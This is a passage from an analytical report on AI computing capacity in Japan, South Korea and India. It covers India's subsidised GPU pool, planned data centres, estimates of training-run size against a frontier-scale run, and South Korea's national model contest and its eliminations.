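By mid-2025 Yotta had put only 1,504 of Sarvam's 4,096 chips into service. The full block has about 1.6 per cent of the computing power that trained Astra. Gnani.ai's allocation is equivalent to about 1,500 GPUs running continuously, and its provider, E2E Networks, agreed to connect them all on one InfiniBand network. Most of the other companies in the pool list between 1,000 and 1,250 chips of several types, so none of them could match even Sarvam's block.

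If Yotta's 8,192 B200s were all running on one network, they would have five times the computing power of Sarvam's block and slightly more than South Korea's NHN Cloud received in 2025. The portal's table doesn't list their location or how many are installed.

### What the mission has spent

*Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026), a report by the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, says the mission had spent about ₹2.8 billion by the end of December 2025, less than 3 per cent of its budget. The mission was then more than a third of the way through its five years. The government cut its allocation for 2025–26 from ₹20 billion to ₹8 billion, then set aside ₹10 billion for 2026–27, half of what the ministry had asked for. The ministry said the early work had gone into setting up institutions and writing guidelines, and that spending had since accelerated.

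IndiaAI had received about ₹4 billion by 9 February 2026, according to veda.ng. That is less than a third of the ₹13.3 billion in subsidies it has allocated, much of which has probably been promised but not yet paid. The gap makes some sense for a rental scheme, because providers can bill only for the hours that somebody uses. When chips sit idle, the government spends less, but the provider earns nothing from expensive hardware.

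### Promised expansion

Vaishnaw said on 17 February 2026 that India would add 20,000 GPUs within a week, according to Republic World's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs in a Week* (2026). By May the number listed had risen by about 7,000. In July he promised more capacity but gave no number or date. Abhishek Singh, a senior IT ministry official who has led the mission, thinks India will need at least 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs, according to Convergence Now's *MeitY's Abhishek Singh*. His estimate is for inference, because he was talking about serving 100 to 200 million people.

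The terms of the next bidding round, for 10,000 GPUs, may be the most important change. The government plans to buy five years of time on these chips in advance and give it to users as they apply, an official told Business Standard (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). The state would then bear the cost of idle chips, but it could much more easily assign a large block of them to a single developer because it would already have bought the time.

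Running 10,000 GPUs continuously for five years comes to 438 million GPU-hours. At ₹140 an hour, roughly the lowest bid for an H100, that would cost ₹61 billion, more than the roughly ₹46 billion set aside for all the mission's computing. B200s at ₹323 an hour would cost ₹141 billion, more than the mission's entire budget. The government could pay for slower chips or fewer hours, but if the official meant 10,000 modern GPUs for five full years, the mission needs more money.

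Vaishnaw has spoken of a second phase since February 2026, but it doesn't appear to have an approved budget. *Push for more AI funds* (Das and Aryan, 2025) reports that when companies asked in September 2025 for the mission's funding to be doubled, a senior official said the ministry wasn't considering it. The mission has spent so little of its first budget that the finance ministry may want to see more use before it approves another.

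Officials are also likely to encourage providers to sell capacity abroad. One official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", and that the providers had asked for permission to sell to anyone. Foreign customers would pay commercial rates, which could keep the providers solvent until Indian demand grows. But long foreign contracts would make it harder to assemble a large block of GPUs for an Indian developer later. Selling to Chinese companies would be difficult because any large contract with them now requires a US licence.

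### The state's own machine

The government has ordered one large AI system for itself, with a speed of about 1.1 exaflops. It will go into a National Informatics Centre data centre at Shastri Park in Delhi. The ministry hasn't said which number format the speed is based on, but if it is 16-bit, the system would be equivalent to about 1,100 H100s. As of August 2026, the system was on order and had no public opening date.

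That is well short of the mission's target of 3,000 GPUs in a state-owned system. However, Entrepreneur reports that Netweb, an Indian server maker, has an order worth about ₹17 billion to supply B200 servers for the mission. At the price South Korea pays per B200, this would buy roughly 2,500 of them, which suggests a larger machine. It isn't clear whether Netweb is supplying Shastri Park, or whether the 1.1 exaflops figure covers only a first stage.

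India's other public machines add little. The National Supercomputing Mission had 40 supercomputers in September 2026 with a combined speed of 68 petaflops (Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research*, 2026). About a thousand H100s would match that speed, assuming it was measured in 64-bit arithmetic, as is normal for scientific machines.

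### Yotta's 95,000 GPUs

Yotta, owned by the Hiranandani property group, has the largest published GPU plan in India. Its chief executive, Sunil Gupta, said the company was "in the process of ordering" 50,000 Rubins and 45,000 GB300s, according to Compute Forecast's *Yotta’s $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India’s AI Race* (2026). (A GB300 combines B300 GPUs with Nvidia's own CPUs.) The chips are for D4, a 120-megawatt data centre in Delhi that Yotta wants to open in 2027. If all the chips were on one network, they would have more computing power than the 100,000 Blackwells that trained Astra.

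D4 doesn't seem to have enough power for all the chips. At about two kilowatts per chip, the rate at Abilene, its 120 megawatts could run 60,000 Blackwells, or fewer if that power also has to cover cooling. Rubins need more power than Blackwells, so D4 could run fewer of them. Yotta would have to expand D4 or put many of the chips elsewhere, and chips split between sites might not work as one cluster.

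The cost is also confusing. Gupta said the Rubins would cost about $7.5 billion with networking, or $150,000 each. Rack prices quoted for Japan's Noetra site work out to much less, between $70,000 and $97,000 per GPU. If the $7.5 billion covers all 95,000 chips, as Compute Forecast assumes, the average is a much more plausible $79,000 or so. Construction would add $750 million.

The total would be more than six times the IndiaAI Mission's whole budget. Yotta hasn't named the customers who would pay for it, and lenders will presumably want it to have long contracts with companies that can afford them. An Indian developer that depends on a 40 per cent subsidy is unlikely to be the main customer.

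Yotta has a smaller plan that is further along. In February 2026 it announced a cluster of 20,736 B300s, to open in August at its campus in Greater Noida, near Delhi. Nvidia agreed to rent part of Yotta's capacity for its cloud service. The full cluster would be equivalent to about 52,000 H100s, several times larger than any cluster now documented in Japan or South Korea. It isn't clear how many of the chips are running.

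### Jamnagar and the US companies

For the other large projects, the owners have usually announced a figure in megawatts or dollars but no GPU count. The table lists what they have announced.

| Site | Owner and partners | Announced size | Stage | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamnagar, Gujarat | Reliance | Several gigawatts, with 120 MW due in late 2026 | Under construction in February 2026 | Reliance and its cloud customers |
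| Visakhapatnam, Andhra Pradesh | Google, with AdaniConneX and Airtel | About 1 GW, $15 billion over 2026–30 | Announced October 2025 | Google and its cloud customers |
| Hyderabad and other cities | Microsoft | $17.5 billion over 2026–29 | Announced December 2025, adding to existing sites | Microsoft's cloud customers |
| Maharashtra and Telangana | Amazon | $12.7 billion by 2030 | Adding to existing sites | Amazon's cloud customers |
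| Tata's HyperVault data centres | Tata, with OpenAI as a customer | 100 MW, possibly rising to 1 GW | Agreement announced February 2026 | OpenAI |

Jamnagar matters most for an Indian frontier run because its owner, Reliance, is an Indian company with the money to build on this scale. Reliance already runs a huge oil refinery there and is developing solar power in the same state. If it used the first 120 megawatts entirely for Blackwell GPUs, the site could hold up to 60,000 of them. But Reliance hasn't published an order of that size, and a data centre for its telecoms and cloud businesses would also contain many ordinary servers.

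In principle, Google could train a frontier model at Visakhapatnam, but it would own both the model and the machines. OpenAI would be in a similar position at Tata's site, though an Indian company would own the building. Indian users might get faster service and be able to keep their data in the country, which many banks and ministries would value.

India's 2026–27 budget encourages this arrangement by exempting foreign cloud companies from tax until 2047 on the business of serving customers around the world from Indian data centres. The largest cloud companies took more than 80 per cent of the data-centre space that customers leased in the first half of 2026, according to Compute Forecast's *India's $200 Billion Data Centre Ambition* (2026). An Indian start-up looking for a large site has to compete with them.

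Indian companies are also trying to build capacity to rent out. The engineering group L&T plans gigawatt-scale "AI factories" with Nvidia, according to Forrester's *India’s AI Infrastructure Bet Faces Its First Real Test*. Forrester expects the results to depend on whether Nvidia's Indian partners can deliver and operate what they have promised. It thinks many Indian companies never got beyond small AI trials because their access to power, cooling and GPUs was unreliable.

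### Power and cooling

India's data centres had a combined capacity of about 1,500 megawatts in 2025, up from 375 in 2020 (Construction World's *India Data Centre Capacity Expands to 1500 MW*). That is less than the power supplied for computing at the two largest US sites combined, and most of it serves ordinary websites and business software. The commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, has called for at least 10 gigawatts by 2030, which would require nearly sevenfold growth in five years, compared with fourfold in the previous five.

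India can probably generate enough electricity. Its peak demand is around 250 gigawatts, so another ten gigawatts would add about 4 per cent. Supplying hundreds of megawatts to one site around the clock is harder. India has added solar power very quickly, but training runs continue through the night, so a site that relies on solar needs batteries or other power stations. The local grid also has to be reliable, because a power cut can stop thousands of GPUs at once and lose the work done since the last saved copy of the model.

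Cooling is more difficult in India than in most places with large AI data centres. Nvidia's newest racks need liquid cooling, and Nvidia says water as warm as 45°C can cool its Rubin chips. That would let operators run without chillers for much of the year, but summer afternoons in Delhi can be hotter than 45°C. Evaporative cooling saves electricity but uses a lot of water. At a typical 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, a 120-megawatt site would need about 5 million litres a day.

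The parliamentary committee's concerns about the mission included power and water use, the cost of hardware and delays in global supply. Coastal sites such as Visakhapatnam and Jamnagar have an advantage on water because they could cool with seawater or desalinate it. Delhi, where Yotta plans D4, is far inland and already short of water in summer.

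## How large a training run each country's chips could carry

The largest documented site now operating in Japan, South Korea or India could complete about 5 per cent of a frontier-scale training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. The possible exception is Yotta's new cluster near Delhi, which could complete about 15 per cent if all its chips are running. Sites planned for 2028 would come much closer to the scale of today's frontier runs, but frontier runs will probably be well beyond their capacity by then.

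### The calculation

The size of a run is the product of four numbers:

size of run (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Unless stated otherwise, the estimates below assume a run of 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation, with 16-bit numbers.

For the H100 and B200, Nvidia's data sheets give the speed of a board with eight GPUs, including the boost from skipping zeros, which ordinary training doesn't use. Halving the figure removes the boost, and dividing by eight then gives the useful peak speed of one chip. For Rubin, Nvidia gives the speed of a single chip without the boost.

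| Chip | Peak speed, 16-bit (operations a second) | Peak speed, 8-bit | One chip's work in 90 days, 16-bit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.0×10¹⁵ | 2.0×10¹⁵ | 3.1×10²¹ |
| B200 | 2.25×10¹⁵ | 4.5×10¹⁵ | 7.0×10²¹ |
| Rubin | 4.0×10¹⁵ | 17.5×10¹⁵ | 1.2×10²² |

South Korea's government has secured the equivalent of about 21,000 B200s, as Nam reported. If they were all in one cluster, they could carry a training run of 21,000 × 2.25×10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8×10⁶, or about 1.5×10²⁶ FLOP, which is 15 per cent of a frontier-scale run.

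Even this estimate is a little high, because the ministry seems to have used 4-bit speeds to convert the chips to B200 equivalents. If the government's total consists of the whole 2025 purchase and some B300s from the 2026 one, the chips would equal only about 16,700 B200s in 16-bit arithmetic, and the training run would be limited to 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP.

The 260,000 GPUs that Nvidia promised South Korea could together perform about 1.8×10²⁷ FLOP if they were all B200s on one network. This is the only total for existing programmes that exceeds today's frontier-scale run, and most of the chips have not arrived.

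India's pool had about 38,000 chips in March. If they were all H100s on one site, they could perform 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP. The longer list from May gives about 1.3×10²⁶ FLOP, counting only Nvidia chips suitable for large training runs.

The computing time India has approved is a better guide to what its developers can use. The 9.3 million GPU-hours reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* come to 1.3×10²⁵ FLOP if every hour is on an H100. The 237 projects therefore share about as much computing as Sarvam's block of 4,096 H100s could do in 90 days. Adding the separate allocations to Sarvam and Gnani.ai raises the total to about 5.8×10²⁵ FLOP, which is less than 6 per cent of a frontier-scale run.

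### Noetra's cluster at two levels of precision

The choice of number format makes the biggest difference to Japan's planned cluster. In 90 days, Noetra's 27,500 Rubins could perform 3.4×10²⁶ FLOP with 16-bit numbers, which is a third of today's frontier-scale run, or 1.5×10²⁷ FLOP with 8-bit numbers, which is one and a half times that run.

The gap is this wide because Nvidia designed Rubin mainly for low-precision work. At 8 bits, Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as the GB200, the type of Blackwell that OpenAI used for Astra, according to SemiAnalysis. Noetra's cluster would therefore match about 96,000 of those Blackwells at 8 bits, compared with 44,000 at 16 bits. The 8-bit figure is higher than IDC's comparison with ABCI 3.0 implied, but IDC gave only a minimum.

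Nvidia goes further and projects that Rubin could train a very large model with a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200 would need. The projection assumes a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. On that basis, Noetra's cluster would slightly outperform the one that trained Astra.

The real figure is probably between the 16-bit and 8-bit figures, because developers usually keep the more sensitive steps at higher precision. Rubin's memory is only about 2.8 times as fast as the GB200's, according to SemiAnalysis, so the chips may spend more time waiting for data. If 8-bit utilisation fell to 20 per cent, the run would be about 7.5×10²⁶ FLOP.

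Leading labs can also use 8-bit numbers, which would roughly double the estimate for Astra. Comparing Noetra's 8-bit figure with a 16-bit estimate of the frontier therefore makes the Japanese cluster look about twice as strong as it should.

### From megawatts to chips

Most planned sites have a power figure but no chip count. Noetra's is one of the few with both. The plan Nvidia announced has 27,500 Rubins and 140 megawatts, or about 196 chips per megawatt. At that ratio, the 1.2 gigawatts that GS plans for the first phase at Donghae would hold about 236,000 Rubins, which could perform 2.9×10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days.

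This ratio could be too low by half. Nvidia says a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubins, or 400 per megawatt, if it uses MaxLPS, its power-management technology. According to Pulse 2.0, Nvidia claims MaxLPS lets operators fit up to 40 per cent more GPUs into the same power budget, so without it Nvidia's figure would still be about 286 per megawatt.

| Site | Power (MW) | Rubins at 196 per MW | Rubins at 400 per MW | Size of 90-day run (FLOP) |
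|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomakomai, first stage (SoftBank) | 50 | 9,800 | 20,000 | 1.2–2.5×10²⁶ |
| D4, Delhi (Yotta) | 120 | 23,600 | 48,000 | 2.9–6.0×10²⁶ |
| Sejong, to 2028 (Naver) | 200 | 39,300 | 80,000 | 4.9–10×10²⁶ |
| Donghae, first phase (GS) | 1,200 | 236,000 | 480,000 | 2.9–6.0×10²⁷ |

These figures are converted from announced power, so they don't show that anyone has ordered the chips. A site that opens in 2029 may also use a newer GPU that does more work per megawatt than Rubin.

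Donghae's 1.2 gigawatts may also include cooling. For sites not run by the largest cloud companies, Epoch AI assumes that total power is 1.4 times what the computers use, which would leave about 860 megawatts for computing. But no correction is needed if Noetra's 140 megawatts also include cooling, because the ratio of 196 chips per megawatt then already accounts for it.

Naver appears to have planned more chips for Sejong than the site could power. It has announced about 100,000 Rubins, which would need 250 megawatts even at Nvidia's standard of 400 chips per megawatt, but it plans to have only 200 megawatts by 2028. It may be counting on later expansion. The results below use the announced number of chips. Estimating the number from the planned power instead would make the training run 40 to 80 per cent as large.

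### Each country against the frontier

The next table gives each run as a percentage of the frontier at the same date. For today's chips, it uses a frontier of 10²⁷ FLOP. For later dates, the lower percentage assumes the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI reports, and the higher one assumes fivefold growth every two years. The frontier at the end of 2028 would be 2.5×10²⁸ FLOP at the faster rate and 5×10²⁷ FLOP at the slower one.

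| Country | One site today | One site when planned sites open | Everything joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2.8×10²⁵, 3% (SoftBank's 4,000 Blackwells, running) | 3.4×10²⁶, 1–7% (Noetra, late 2028) | 7.8×10²⁵, 8% (main subsidised and public machines, running in mid-2025) |
| South Korea | At most 5.4×10²⁵, 5% (NHN Cloud's 7,656 B200s, delivered) | 1.2×10²⁷, 5–25% (Sejong, late 2028); 2.9×10²⁷, 2–26% (Donghae, late 2029) | 1.5×10²⁶, 15% (government's chips, secured); 1.8×10²⁷, 7–36% (all 260,000, promised, if delivered by late 2028) |
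| India | 1.3×10²⁵, 1% (Sarvam's 4,096 H100s, allocated) | 2.9×10²⁶, 6–13% (Yotta's D4, late 2027) | 1.2×10²⁶, 12% (38,000 chips, listed) |

India's entry for today is the least certain. Yotta's cluster of 20,736 B300s, which was due to open in August, could perform about 1.5×10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days if all its chips are working. The table's D4 entry is based on the site's power. If Yotta somehow put all 95,000 of the GPUs it says it is ordering on one network, they could perform about 9.4×10²⁶ FLOP.

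Other countries that host US labs or their suppliers are further ahead. Epoch AI expected Malaysia's largest site to have 490,000 H100-equivalents by October 2026, which could carry a run of about 1.5×10²⁷ FLOP on the same assumptions. OpenAI's planned site in the United Arab Emirates should reach 2 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, enough for a run of 6.2×10²⁷ FLOP. Attracting a foreign lab would also be the quickest way for Japan, South Korea or India to host a run of that size.

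Several sites linked together could carry a larger training run than any one of them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates that sites with 10 gigawatts in total could carry a run of 5×10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days, at 30 per cent utilisation. South Korea's planned 8.4 gigawatts would hold about 1.65 million Rubins at Noetra's ratio of chips to power. If SK, GS and Naver built all of it by the end of 2029, linked the sites and reserved them for one run for 90 days, they could perform 2×10²⁸ FLOP. This is the only plan in the three countries that might reach the frontier if the frontier's growth slows. If the frontier keeps growing fivefold a year, the run would be only 16 per cent of frontier size.

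### What would change the result

Noetra's cluster has the most certain chip count of the planned sites, so it is the best site for testing the assumptions. The next table compares several possible runs with the frontier at the end of 2028.

| Noetra run | Size (FLOP) | Frontier stays at 10²⁷ | Grows fivefold in two years | Grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 90 days, 20% utilisation | 1.7×10²⁶ | 17% | 3% | 0.7% |
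| 16-bit, 90 days, 40% | 3.4×10²⁶ | 34% | 7% | 1.4% |
| 16-bit, 270 days, 40% | 1.0×10²⁷ | 103% | 21% | 4% |
| 8-bit, 90 days, 40% | 1.5×10²⁷ | 150% | 30% | 6% |
| 8-bit, 270 days, 40% | 4.5×10²⁷ | 449% | 90% | 18% |

Utilisation matters least here. Forty per cent is reasonable for an experienced team on a good network, but a new team could easily do worse. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining at two Chinese labs, whose H800 chips have slower connections than the H100. Halving Noetra's utilisation would reduce its training compute about as much as losing half its GPUs, but even perfect utilisation wouldn't close the gap with a fast-growing frontier.

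A longer run helps more, up to Epoch AI's limit of about nine months (range 6.1 to 14.2). Noetra could train for nine months, but a run that started at the end of 2028 would finish around September 2029. On the slower growth path, the frontier would by then have reached 9×10²⁷ FLOP, and the best case in the table would fall from 90 per cent of the frontier to about half.

How fast the frontier grows matters most, and the recent evidence is mixed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The computing power that a dollar buys also grows by about 35 per cent a year, so the amount they can buy would grow between four and five and a half times a year. Fivefold annual growth in the size of training runs therefore remains plausible for now. But the same page reports that total AI computing capacity has recently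 grown only 2.6-fold a year. The leading labs can outgrow that by taking a larger share of the world's chips, though not indefinitely.

Better training methods also give the three countries a more achievable goal: reaching today's frontier later. If training methods keep improving about threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a run of 3.4×10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2028 would match one of about 3×10²⁷ FLOP using 2026 methods. Even if efficiency only doubled each year, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, it would match one of about 1.4×10²⁷ FLOP. A competent team at Noetra could therefore plausibly train a model as good as one that took 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, provided the best methods spread beyond the labs that invent them. That model would be very useful by present standards but about two years behind the frontier.

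### Why one run is not enough

All these estimates cover only the final run of a single model. Labs also use their research computing to run experiments, generate synthetic training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu have published the most recent comparison of how much of the spending on research computing goes to the final runs of released models.

| Company | Period of spending | Spending on computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
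|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The Chinese labs Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed their total spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. To estimate the cost of the labs' final training runs, Denain and Wu reversed the formula above. They divided each model's FLOP by the useful speed of a GPU to get GPU-hours, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour.

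The estimates are rough, especially for MiniMax. About 40 per cent of its figure comes from one video model, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would be about 12 per cent, though that is an underestimate because the total still includes research on video. Experiments also tend to use GPUs less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending measured here.

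It is unclear whether national teams may be able to skip many of the experiments by copying what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits that idea, but Z.ai was also behind the frontier and divided its spending much as OpenAI did. Denain and Wu don't draw a firm conclusion because their data cover only three companies and have wide error ranges. A government would be unwise to plan on using much more than a quarter of its research computing for final runs.

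A 90-day run on Noetra's entire cluster would use 25 per cent of the cluster's annual compute, a larger share than any of the three companies devoted to final runs. At OpenAI's proportion, the final run would last 35 days and shrink to about 1.3×10²⁶ FLOP with 16-bit numbers. To keep the run at 90 days, Noetra would need 2.6 such clusters in total for research and development at OpenAI's proportion, or 1.1 at MiniMax's.

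Reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, would take a further share. The model attempts large numbers of tasks, and the training software rewards its successes. The GPUs spend much of their time generating these attempts, a form of inference that makes poor use of their peak speed. Denain and Wu describe utilisation of 5 to 20 per cent for this stage, and they use an even lower range in their appendix. If Noetra spent half of a 90-day run on reinforcement learning at 10 per cent utilisation, the total would fall from 3.4×10²⁶ to 2.1×10²⁶ FLOP.

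A lab also has to serve the finished model, which Epoch AI estimates took about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025. If final training runs still took 9.6 per cent of the other half, they used roughly 5 per cent of the company's total. This combines figures from two years, but the result is plausible for OpenAI. At that share, a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, running for a year at 40 per cent utilisation, would have about 1.1×10²⁷ FLOP for final runs.

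With the same division, if a single lab controlled all 260,000 GPUs promised to South Korea, and they were all B200s, its final training runs would total only about 3.5×10²⁶ FLOP a year. That is about a fifth of the 1.8×10²⁷ FLOP the same chips could put into one 90-day run if the lab didn't also have to do research and serve users.

Scattered pools are more useful for this other work than for a final run. Separate sites can generate the attempts used in reinforcement learning and send them to the main cluster. Japan could reserve Noetra's cluster for the largest jobs and do the rest elsewhere. METI expected the machines it subsidises to reach 60 exaflops by March 2028, a little over half the 16-bit speed of Noetra's cluster. The subsidised machines and Noetra's cluster together would provide about 1.5 times the computing of Noetra's cluster alone. That would be enough for one 90-day run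 a year at MiniMax's proportion but not at OpenAI's, and only if the companies now renting the subsidised machines gave them up.

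## What has been trained on this compute so far

The best-documented language models from Japan, South Korea and India each took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of a frontier-scale run. Even so, a newer South Korean model, Motif 3, ranked tenth in the world in August 2026. The same month, the South Korean government dropped Motif 3's developer from the national model competition.

The table covers models whose developers have published the amount of text used in training. The estimates again assume six operations per parameter for each token. Most of these models are mixtures of experts, so the estimates include only the parameters active for a given token. The last row shows DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for comparison.

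| Model | Developer | Released | Parameters, total / active | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 | SK Telecom, South Korea | Around January 2026 | 519 / 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0×10²⁴ |
| K-EXAONE | LG, South Korea | Around January 2026 | 236 / 23 billion | 11 trillion | 1.5×10²⁴ |
| Solar Open | Upstage, South Korea | Around January 2026 | 102 / 12 billion | 20 trillion | 1.4×10²⁴ |
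| LLM-jp-3 172B | National Institute of Informatics, Japan | December 2024 | 172 / 172 billion | 2.1 trillion | 2.2×10²⁴ |
| PLaMo-100B | Preferred Networks, Japan | 2024 | 100 / 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2×10²⁴ |
| Sarvam 105B | Sarvam, India | Early 2026 | 105 / 10 billion | 12 trillion | 7×10²³ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, China | December 2024 | 671 / 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3×10²⁴ |

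### South Korea's elimination contest

Fifteen consortia applied to the competition that South Korea's science ministry opened in June 2025. In August the ministry chose five: LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, the start-up Upstage and NC AI, the AI subsidiary of a games company. It planned to review them about every six months and drop one each time until two remained.

The government used part of the contest's budget of about $350 million to rent about 3,000 H100-equivalents from SK Telecom and Naver for the first round, and lent them to the other three teams, according to Kan and colleagues. It spent about $45 million on data, mostly books, news articles and broadcasts that all five teams could use. Each team also got about $2 million to buy data of its own.

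Benchmarks counted for 40 per cent of the first-round score, expert reviews for 35 per cent and user tests for 25 per cent. In January 2026 LG's K-EXAONE came first overall, according to The Star's *Korea kicks off AI Squid Game in bid to compete with US*. NC AI came last and left the contest. The ministry then disqualified Naver for using parts of a Chinese model.

Naver's model handled images and sound with encoders, small separate networks that turn a picture or a recording into numbers the main model can process. Naver had taken these from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. The ministry let teams copy a foreign design but required them to train every component themselves from scratch. Kan and colleagues report that the ministry settled this rule only after the teams had submitted their models, and that Naver said it had its own encoders ready to swap in.

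The ministry's aim was reasonable, because a contest meant to prove that South Korea can build every part of a model shouldn't reward borrowed parts. But the encoders posed little practical danger, since Naver already had the files. The decision also removed one of the few South Korean companies that had trained large language models before ChatGPT.

Upstage faced a similar accusation and survived. A rival said Upstage's Solar Open closely resembled GLM-4.5-Air, another Chinese model. Upstage held a public session to verify how it had built Solar Open, and the rival apologised.

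The ministry held an extra selection to fill the empty place and chose Motif, a spinoff of Moreh, a South Korean company that makes software for AI hardware. Motif's first pretrained model, released in June 2025, had only 2.6 billion parameters.

### The second round

All four remaining teams released new models in July 2026. The index in the table below is a score out of 100 that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, calculates from several tests. The model sizes come from *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교* (서, 2026), and the scores from *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026). The fourth column shows how much compute it would take to train each model from scratch on 10 trillion tokens.

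| Model | Team | Parameters, total / active | FLOP per 10 trillion tokens | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | Motif | 314 / 13 billion | 8×10²³ | 47 |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | 250 / 15 billion | 9×10²³ | 37 |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 688 / 33 billion | 2.0×10²⁴ | 35 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG | 750 / 37 billion | 2.2×10²⁴ | 31 |

The fewer active parameters a model had, the better it scored. According to the ministry, Motif 3 was the best model from outside the United States and China, though the leading Chinese open models were still ahead.

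On 18 August the ministry eliminated Motif. Vice science minister Ryu Je-myung said the company had shown outstanding technology but had done less well on usability and applicability (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*).

*독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) gives the ministry's breakdown of the points, which shows how this happened. Of the 40 points for benchmarks, 25 depended on the Artificial Analysis index. Motif got 11.9 of those 25, so the ministry evidently scaled each model's index score from 100 points down to 25, which reduced Motif's 16-point lead over LG to 4 points. The other 15 benchmark points came from a South Korean public agency's test that barely separated the teams, with an average of 13.05 and a top score of 13.4.

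Ten outside experts scored the teams out of 35, and the gap between the best and worst teams was 2.4 points. The remaining 25 points came from users (49 heads of AI start-ups and 185 members of the public), and there the gap was 5 points. Motif came last with both groups, so it lost 7.4 points to the leaders, more than it had gained on benchmarks. If the ministry had given the top model on the index all 25 points and scaled the others to match, Motif would have led LG by about 8.5 points on that measure and would probably have finished ahead of it overall.

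Kan and colleagues call the result baffling. Users knew which company had made each model, so they may have favoured famous names. Kan and colleagues also heard that the experts worried about foreign investors taking Motif's technology abroad. That concern is odd because the contest requires teams to publish their models.

The ministry has a better defence than this suggests, because it had agreed the criteria with the teams and published them in advance. Motif's licence also required companies to get written permission for commercial use. SK Telecom and LG let anyone use and sell adapted versions of their models, and LG dropped its first-round model's restrictions to allow this. Upstage also allowed commercial use, provided that adapted models carried the Solar name. A low mark for Motif was defensible if the aim was to get a model into South Korean companies quickly, but the marking was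 a poor way to choose a team to train a much larger model.

Motif filed an objection on 27 August, asking for detailed scores but not for reinstatement. In October the ministry was still working with only the other three teams.

Motif probably lost most of its hardware when it was eliminated. The government lent each team about 768 B200s in the first half of 2026, the same number that Kan and colleagues say Motif could use. Motif's chips were therefore presumably the state's, and eliminated teams lose access to those. If so, public compute helped produce the country's best model, and the government then withdrew that compute from the team that built it.

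### From 1,000 chips to 10,000

The three remaining teams each get about 1,000 B200s for the third round, and the ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027. The teams are far from the contest's 95 per cent target. Upstage scored 37 points, 79 per cent of Motif's score, and Motif ranked tenth. On the public agency's easier test, the four teams averaged 87 per cent of full marks.

The government has acknowledged that the goal has become harder to reach, according to Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. It now plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), ten times the contest's budget, in a separate frontier project. 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* reports that 3.85 trillion won would pay for 10,000 Rubin GPUs and 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens of high-quality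 data.

The money looks likely to be available. *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026), published the day after a parliamentary session on 2 December, put the science ministry's AI spending for 2027 at 9.4 trillion won, the same as in the draft budget. According to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026), the ministry planned to invite applications as soon as the budget passed and to choose a recipient around February.

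The project doesn't aim to match the leading US labs. In an interview published by 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*, Ryu called competing with them on equal terms unrealistic. He thought South Korea could approach the level of the top Chinese open models if private investors also contributed.

That is a more plausible goal. The South Korean government would be investing sixteen times as much as the Chinese lab Z.ai spent on research computing in the year to mid-2025. Chinese labs have surely raised their spending since then, but money shouldn't be the main obstacle. If they were connected on one network, the 10,000 Rubin chips could support a 90-day training run of about 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP using 16-bit numbers. This is 12 per cent of a frontier-scale run today, but more than 50 times the estimate for any South Korean model in the first table.

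Private money could make the cluster larger. An opposition lawmaker put the planned private contribution at 11 trillion won, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*. If the project raised that much and spent it in the same proportions as the public money, it could buy about 34,000 Rubins, more than Noetra plans to install. No company appears to have committed any of it yet.

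Experts quoted by Lee doubt that South Korea needs both projects. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to prefer the frontier model if it succeeds. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, answered a similar criticism by saying that industry often needs cheaper, faster or more specialised models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). He is right, but an adapted open model from abroad could often meet that need too.

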